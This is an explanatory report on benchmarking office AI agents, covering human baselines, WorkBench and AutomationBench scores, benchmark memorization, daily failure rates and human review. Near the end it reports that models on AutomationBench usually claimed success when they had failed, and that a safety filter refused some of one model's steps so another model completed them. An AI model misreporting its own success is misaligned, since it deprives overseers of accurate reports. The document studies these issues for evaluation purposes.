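The assistant used GPT-6 Astra and could read and act in the person's mail, chat and calendar, but couldn't open documents or spreadsheets. The eight tasks in the first experiment needed neither spreadsheets nor specialist knowledge. Models mostly failed these tasks through poor judgement, so the choice of tasks favours people a little.

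| Who did the eight tasks | Checks met | Workdays fully passed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, highest reasoning setting | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone, highest reasoning setting | 79.1% | 54.0% |

People working alone fully passed only 5 of 81 workdays. With the assistant, the share of checks the same people met rose by 20.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 13.9 to 26.5), and 19 of the 21 people improved.

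People with the assistant met fewer checks than GPT-6 Astra did alone but passed more whole days. One bad promise fails a day, so an agent can meet a high share of checks and still pass few whole days. People may have prevented some of those mistakes. The evidence is thin, though, because the agent's 8.6% pass rate over 24 runs on these tasks amounts to only about two days.

In the second experiment, people with the assistant met 58.7% of the checks and fully passed 19.8% of workdays. On the same 28 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra alone met 93.7% and passed 76.9%. The assistant's inability to open files hurt performance more here because these tasks depended more on documents.

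Barres and colleagues also compared people with the average of the eleven models on 27 tasks, by what each check required.

| Kind of check | People | Average agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 26 points |
| Organizational, apart from discretion | 53% | 74% | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 1 point |

The interval around the one-point lead runs from 11 points behind to 15 points ahead, so the data can't show who is better at keeping a confidence or treating a colleague fairly. Most of the human results in this table also reflect AI help, because 126 of the 186 workdays included the assistant. Agents might have a bigger lead on the technical checks if people worked alone, because an assistant seems most likely to help with those.

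### Why these scores are a floor

Barres and colleagues call the human scores a floor, meaning that the same people would probably do better in their own jobs. The fast clock is the clearest reason. One agent turn takes 30 simulated seconds, which is 3.75 real seconds on the desk, long enough for a person to read about 15 words. An agent can read a 2,000-word contract in one turn. A person reading 240 words a minute needs more than eight real minutes, during which over an hour of simulated time passes and a deadline may be missed.

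The participants were also new to the company, so they didn't know, as a real financial analyst would, which colleague to trust about a disputed figure. They said they had never encountered the situation before on 98 of the 254 workdays and had encountered it only once on another 95. The desk was also unfamiliar, despite the practice days. The argument of Styles and colleagues therefore applies here in full, and the 39.6% depends on the desk and its clock as well as on the people.

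It is hard to tell how far the true figure is above the floor. Participants gave reasons for 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would, or probably would, have met 204 of them in their own jobs. But they judged their own work poorly. Their estimates of their scores were 27 points too high on average and did not correlate with their actual scores.

Faulty grading explains little of the low scores. In 79 cases, a participant insisted they had done what a check required. Reviewers compared each claim with the record of the person's actions and found that the grader was right in 43 cases and partly right in 30, for example because the person had sent the right message too late or to the wrong colleague. The grader was wrong in two cases, and the check was unfair in four. Counting those six checks as met would raise the score of people working alone and with help by only 0.7 points.

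Some choices may have raised the human scores. Barres and colleagues left out seven workdays on two tasks that nobody finished, because the desk couldn't make large spreadsheet edits quickly enough. This was reasonable if the aim was to measure people, but it removed the clearest case of a poor interface holding them back. Counting those days as zero would have lowered the human score in the second experiment from 58.7% to about 54.5%.

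To find out how high the floor is, researchers could repeat some of the tasks at normal speed, after participants had spent several days at the simulated company. This would be expensive. The 254 workdays lasted up to an hour each and cost at least $25,400 in pay. At the same hourly rate, eight-hour days would cost about $200,000.

### A procedure for WorkBench

A human baseline for WorkBench would be much simpler, because nobody in it replies and no deadline passes while the person reads. The researcher would first build screens for the calendar, mailbox, customer list, project board and website charts, connected to WorkBench's data. The person would start each task with the same data as the agent, and the same program would grade both.

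The screens should work like ordinary office software, so people could scroll through all 300 events instead of seeing five at a time. The researcher could measure how much the screens matter without having anyone type function calls, by building two versions, for example with and without a calendar search box, and having everyone use each version for half of the tasks. If scores hardly differ, there is much less reason to worry that a human baseline mainly measures the interface.

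*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes tests of general mental abilities, recommends a broad sample of adults with at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education. An office benchmark should instead recruit people who do the job, such as sales administrators and project coordinators, and exclude anyone who wrote the tasks. Paying for correct work, as Barres and colleagues did, discourages participants from rushing.

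**Training.** People need enough practice that the study doesn't measure their first hour with new software. The practice requests should come from templates that aren't in the test, because someone who has practised cancelling Nadia's next meeting has learned how to do every request built from that template. Practice can reasonably end when people's times on these requests stop falling. Preparation can be much longer for specialist work. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, paid its 24 experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began.

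Human participants should receive the same task wording as the agent, along with the sandbox's date and the rule about meeting hours. They should also be able to copy text from the request, since a single typing mistake in an email would fail the task. The researcher could report separately how many human failures came only from such mistakes. The researcher should also either forbid AI tools or give everyone the same one and record how it is used.

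If the time limit is too tight, the score measures speed. Ten minutes per task is probably ample, and the researcher can report the time taken alongside the score.

One task from each of the 69 templates is enough, because further tasks from the same template add little. Assuming three minutes per task, a person would finish in about three and a half hours. The researcher should randomise the order so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same tasks.

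The CoworkerBench study gives a rough idea of how many people to recruit. The average score of its 21 participants working alone had a 95% interval of 33.4% to 46.0%, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points in individual scores. If WorkBench scores varied as much, the interval for n people would extend about 1.96 × 15 / √n points on either side of the average.

| People | Approximate 95% interval |
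|---|---|
| 2 | ±21 points |
| 10 | ±9 points |
| 21 | ±6 points |
| 35 | ±5 points |

Individual scores would probably vary less on WorkBench, because each person would do 69 short tasks instead of four long days. But two people, a common minimum in these studies, are enough only to check that the tasks can be solved.

The researcher should write down the rules for excluding results before seeing any scores. An outage is a good reason to exclude a result, and so is a person walking away from the computer. A very fast result isn't enough reason on its own. Barres and colleagues reviewed 13 workdays that took less than ten minutes and kept them all.

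*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, covers most of what readers need to know about a human baseline in any field: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. The table applies these items to WorkBench, with invented entries.

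| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| People | 35 sales administrators and project coordinators, from a recruitment agency |
| Software | Two versions of the screens, each used for half of the tasks |
| Training | About an hour of practice, until times stopped falling |
| AI help | None |
| Tasks | One per template, from the corrected 2026 version |
| Scores | Average with its interval, the range across people, and the best score on each task shown separately |
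| Time | Median per task, with a limit of ten minutes |
| Exclusions | Number and reasons, and the average if they counted as failures |
| Differences from the agent's test | People saw whole lists, while the agent's searches returned five results |

The agent should then run on the same 69 tasks, because its average over all 690 would include a different mix of requests.

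## What a high score says about a real workplace

WorkBench has no human baseline, so its scores show only how models compare with each other and how often they fail. Styles and Miller reran the benchmark in 2026 with 24 models in one harness, and Claude Fable 5 did best. It completed 97.7% of the 690 tasks and had side effects in 1.9%, which means it failed about 16 tasks, about 13 of them with side effects. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of tasks and had side effects in 26%.

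### Scores, costs and remaining errors

An earlier version of the rerun covered 21 models and did not yet include Fable 5. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Cost per task | Tasks completed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | $0.003 | 63.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.016 | 25.8% | 38.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.022 | 80.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | $0.036 | 52.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.076 | 87.7% | 3.0% |
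| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.182 | 88.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.206 | 87.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $0.307 | 56.7% | 22.3% |

That version did not include the correction to the chart tasks, which affected up to 56 tasks, or 8.1 points. Part of the 8.9-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 may therefore come from the grader. Styles and Miller remark that the strongest agents fail almost entirely in harmless ways, which also fits these earlier figures better, since Opus 4.8 failed 11.2% of tasks but had side effects in only 2.5%.

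Fable 5 costs up to $0.36 per task, about 120 times as much as Qwen3.5. Both figures are upper estimates, because they ignore the discounts providers give for repeated text. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over 30 tasks, Kimi would save an office about $10 compared with Fable 5 but cause about 1.5 more side effects. Few managers would accept that saving of roughly $7 per extra side effect if it meant an email went to the wrong customer.

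The best models have stopped making several errors that were common in 2024. They write their tool calls correctly, find free calendar slots and update the right event. They look up email addresses instead of inventing them, although GPT-5.5 once wrote to an address ending in "example".

The remaining errors are mostly reasoning mistakes. In one task, the agent had to compare the growth in engaged users with the growth in average session duration, and act if the first was larger. Opus 4.8 instead compared the percentage growth in users with the latest session duration, a raw number. In another, the user wanted a meeting with Dmitri if he had overdue tasks. He had two unfinished tasks due that day but none overdue, and a model booked the meeting anyway.

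Nobody seems to have published WorkBench scores for the models released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Harder tests do have newer results. The best score on AutomationBench was 9.9% in April 2026. By early December, the best model in each of the six business areas completed between 43.3% (HR) and 68.0% (marketing and operations) of the tasks, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Different models lead in different areas, so no single model can have an overall score above about 58%.

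### Whether models remember the answers

Styles and Miller give three reasons why their results may be too favourable. The sandbox is simpler than a real office, and Hua and Lian's experiment showed that agents do worse when they have to search a whole company's files. WorkBench's tasks and answers have been on the public internet since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. There is also no private test set, so nobody can measure how much seeing the answers helped those models. Styles and Miller therefore call the improvement since 2024 an upper bound on real progress.

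A model that has already seen the tasks could benefit in two ways. It might have memorized a particular answer, such as that cancelling the next meeting with Nadia means deleting event 00000035. Or it might have learned the benchmark's patterns, such as that searches return five results and that many conditions are false. Separating these effects from ability requires two kinds of private test.

To detect remembered answers, researchers can generate new tasks from the existing templates and fill the databases with new records, so that a remembered meeting ID, for example, is no longer correct. WorkBench's scripts make this easy. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test of electrical engineering, used this method with a private random seed, and every agent scored at least as high on the new cases as on the public ones.

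An agent that had learned the templates would still pass that test. To detect this, the designers would have to write new templates, keep them private and, hardest of all, make them as difficult as the old ones. Shepard and Salimans deliberately made AutomationBench's private tasks harder than the public ones, so a lower private score would not be evidence of memorization. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public ones, with gaps from −0.8 to 9.6 points. The team treats these gaps only as a reason to investigate, since the two halves may differ in other ways.

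Older models can help correct for differences in difficulty between public and private tasks. Suppose a new model scores 98% on public tasks and 92% on private ones, while a model trained before 2024 scores 57% and 54%. (The private scores are invented.) The older model can't have seen either set, so its 3-point gap reflects a difference in difficulty, and about 3 of the new model's 6 points might come from memory. Small effects would be hard to detect. With 690 public and 690 private tasks, each set equivalent to about 163 independent tasks, a real fall from 97.7% to 94.7% would be about 1.4 standard errors.

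Memorized tasks probably don't explain most of the progress on WorkBench. GPT-5.1 came out long after the benchmark and scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo, so even if it saw the tasks in training, that was not enough to put it ahead. The rise on AutomationBench is better evidence of real progress because Zapier keeps the scored tasks private. Changes to AutomationBench since April, over several versions, may explain part of the rise, but they can hardly explain an increase from 10% to over 40% in every area.

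A new test set can also have faults. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a well-known coding benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Thirty tasks a day

If an assistant handled 30 requests a day, with the same mix as WorkBench, and each had an independent 97.7% chance of success, the chance of a day without any failure would be 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. The expected number of harmful actions, using WorkBench's broad definition of side effects, would be 30 × 0.019 = 0.57 a day, or about 11 in a month of 20 working days. At GPT-4's 2024 rate, it would be about eight a day.

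| Completion rate | Days of 30 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97.7% | 50% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.65% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

To get through nine days out of ten without a failure, the agent would need to succeed on about 99.65% of tasks. A WorkBench score could not confirm that it had reached this level, because 95% confidence would require about 850 independent tasks completed without a failure.

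The 50% estimate for days without a failure is itself uncertain. With an effective sample of 163 tasks, the 95% interval for Fable 5's completion rate is about 94% to 99%, which corresponds to 16% to 76% of days without a failure.

In a real office, the tasks of one day are related, and an agent may be weak at only some kinds of work. For example, it might never fail on ordinary days but have a 23% chance of failing each request on reporting days, which make up one day in ten. Its average failure rate would still be 2.3%, yet about 90% of days would pass without a problem. The employer would get the same number of failures, but on days when someone could be ready for them. One mistake can also cause another, which adds failures. If the agent assigns a customer to the wrong salesperson in the morning, it may email that salesperson about the customer in the afternoon. This can't happen in WorkBench,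 which resets its data before every task.

The mix of tasks can make the estimate too high or too low. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests on CRM-Agent-Bench, 16 systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of tasks. At the top rate, an agent given 30 such tasks a day would complete them all about once every 200 days. But employees choose what to delegate, and after a few weeks they stop giving the agent the requests it gets wrong.

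The calculation also assumes that an agent works as well in the office as in the sandbox. The tests with simulated workdays suggest that noise, incomplete requests and colleagues who don't answer would lower its success rate. But an agent in regular use can also learn, which WorkBench doesn't allow. In Microsoft's CORPGEN tests, agents that stored records of completed tasks and reused them for similar work raised their completion rate from 8.7% to 15.2%. Some tests may also understate what agents achieve because of how they are graded. In the same project, grading from screenshots and action logs agreed with human judgements about 40% of the time, compared with about 90% for inspecting the finished files.

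### What people add

The estimate of 0.57 harmful actions a day assumes that nobody checks the agent's work, but most companies don't use agents that way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or in pilot tests. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check the results. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent followed a sequence of steps that the developers had fixed in advance.

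Teams named reliability as their main difficulty and dealt with it mostly by limiting what the agent could do. Some agents could read data but not change it, some could see only what their user was allowed to see, and some drafted actions for an expert to approve. A WorkBench agent with all 26 tools is limited only by the user's request, so its score may be lower than the success rate of a well-restricted agent with the same model.

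The study provides little evidence of how often the agents succeeded, because the teams volunteered, most came from the researchers' professional networks, and failed projects were unlikely to take part. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own, so they could not have compared a test score with results in use.

How much people have to check depends on whether the agent's mistakes are easy to spot. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 audits of patient records. For each one, the agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and a rule decided which verdicts a clinician should review. The researchers chose the rule that needed the least review to reach a target of 76% correct, then tested it on held-out cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review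 of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

The same reasoning applies to the 30 office tasks. If someone checked three at random and corrected any mistakes, the chance of a day with no uncorrected mistakes would rise from 50% to 53%. If the checks caught half of the agent's failures, it would rise to 71%. The agent's own report is a poor guide to which tasks to check, since the models on AutomationBench usually claimed success when they had failed. It would be safer to check actions that are hard to reverse, such as deletions and emails to people outside the company.

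### Evidence from companies that use agents

The largest controlled study comes from customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed an August 2024 experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, which answered standard enquiries while they handled the rest. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves. The agent handled few chats because fewer than 10% were standard enough for it.

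Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to contact Alibaba again about the same problem within a week. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats that the agent could handle. A grader that checked only whether the problem was solved would not have detected the lower ratings.

When the agent passed on a problem it could not solve, the human worker usually kept up the quality of service. Takeovers worked less well when the customer was already frustrated, and workers then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, so human review has to come early. Workers gave more attention to the chats they handled alone, and service across all chats became faster without a material change in quality. The agent dates from 2024, so a current one might get better ratings.

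Results are more favourable in email security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and were up to 77% more accurate. About 83% of the productivity gain came from how the agent ordered the emails, and only 17% from its verdicts and explanations. Because a person still decides, an agent that puts the most suspicious emails first can be useful even if it misjudges some of them, and a completion rate would undervalue this help.

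Neither experiment tested an agent with free access to a company's calendar, mailbox and project board. The closest evidence on ordinary requests comes from *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks are based on sessions in which employees of an AI company with more than 100 staff used an agent between March and May 2026. On 120 of these tasks, the best combination of model and harness scored 0.663 out of 1. The score measures quality, not the share of tasks completed, and newer models would probably do better.

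The way the researchers built the tasks shows why field evidence is hard to turn into a test. Of 5,291 requests, they kept only the 852 (16%) that had their files available, made sense on their own and could be reproduced in a sandbox. They then rewrote each as a single message. They don't report how the original sessions turned out, so nobody can compare the score with the help employees actually got.

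Some figures for the gap between tests and real use rest on little evidence. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cites a 37% gap between laboratory tests and production, but takes the number from another paper. Mehta also reports that a score combining cost, speed and reliability predicts production success better than accuracy does, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.41. However, the analysis measured success by how ready 15 experts thought the agents were, not by results after deployment. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews stronger evidence, but on software engineering and clinical work.

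### The same tasks in a sandbox and in use

To measure the gap directly, researchers would have to give an agent the same requests in a sandbox and in a live office system. No published study seems to have done this for calendar, email, CRM or project-management software, though two have done it in other domains.

*MapSatisfyBench* (2026) ran two models on 100 map requests, once with live map services and once in a sandbox with stored or simulated responses. The results were broadly similar, with slightly higher scores on several measures in the sandbox. This is reassuring for tasks that, like map searches, only look things up, but most WorkBench tasks change records.

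*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated smart home with a real one. The simulator passed all 240 trials in which an agent controlled the lights. A camera in the real home recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second, such as a lamp still glowing just after the agent had switched it off. A check of the lights' final state found nothing wrong. A lamp that goes out slightly late does no harm, but an office test that checks only the final state would miss an invitation that an agent sent and then withdrew.

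They measure the gap with the *false clearance risk*, which is the share of runs that pass in the simulator but fail in use. If an office agent completed 97.7% of tasks in a sandbox and 5% of those successes failed in the real system, it would complete about 93% in use. The chance of 30 tasks without a failure would then fall from 50% to about 11%. (This assumes that tasks which fail in the sandbox also fail in use.)

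A company could estimate this risk without letting the agent act unsupervised. It would run each request in a sandbox, which is a private copy of its systems, and also in the live systems, where the software would hold every email, deletion and change until a person approved it. Differences between the agent's actions in the two would show which parts of the sandbox were unrealistic. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes the general case for using both kinds of test, since a sandbox gives every agent the same conditions and live use includes what the sandbox leaves out.

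### Questions to ask about a published score

- How much of our work resembles these tasks, and does the publisher report scores by area?
- What were the failures? Fable 5's WorkBench score leaves about 16, few enough for someone to read in an afternoon, and an email to a stranger matters more than a disputed chart.
- Could the model have seen the tasks? A score on private tasks of the same difficulty is the best answer, and a buyer should ask how the publisher checked the difficulty.
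- How much would a person have to check to reach the reliability we need, and can the agent's mistakes be spotted in time to correct them?
- Does the model that we would buy complete the tasks itself? On AutomationBench, a safety filter refused some of Claude Fable 5.1's steps, so Claude Opus 5 had to help with 260 of the 657 tasks. The leaderboard marks the resulting 31.4% as not directly comparable with other scores.
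- Who will repeat the test when the model changes? One team in Pan and colleagues' interviews kept old models running because newer ones broke its agent. In a survey of 27 companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products.
- How did the agent do on our own requests? If it completes 100 varied requests without a failure in a private copy of the company's systems, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 3%. With 300, the limit falls to about 1%, which still allows a failure on roughly one day in four at 30 requests a day.
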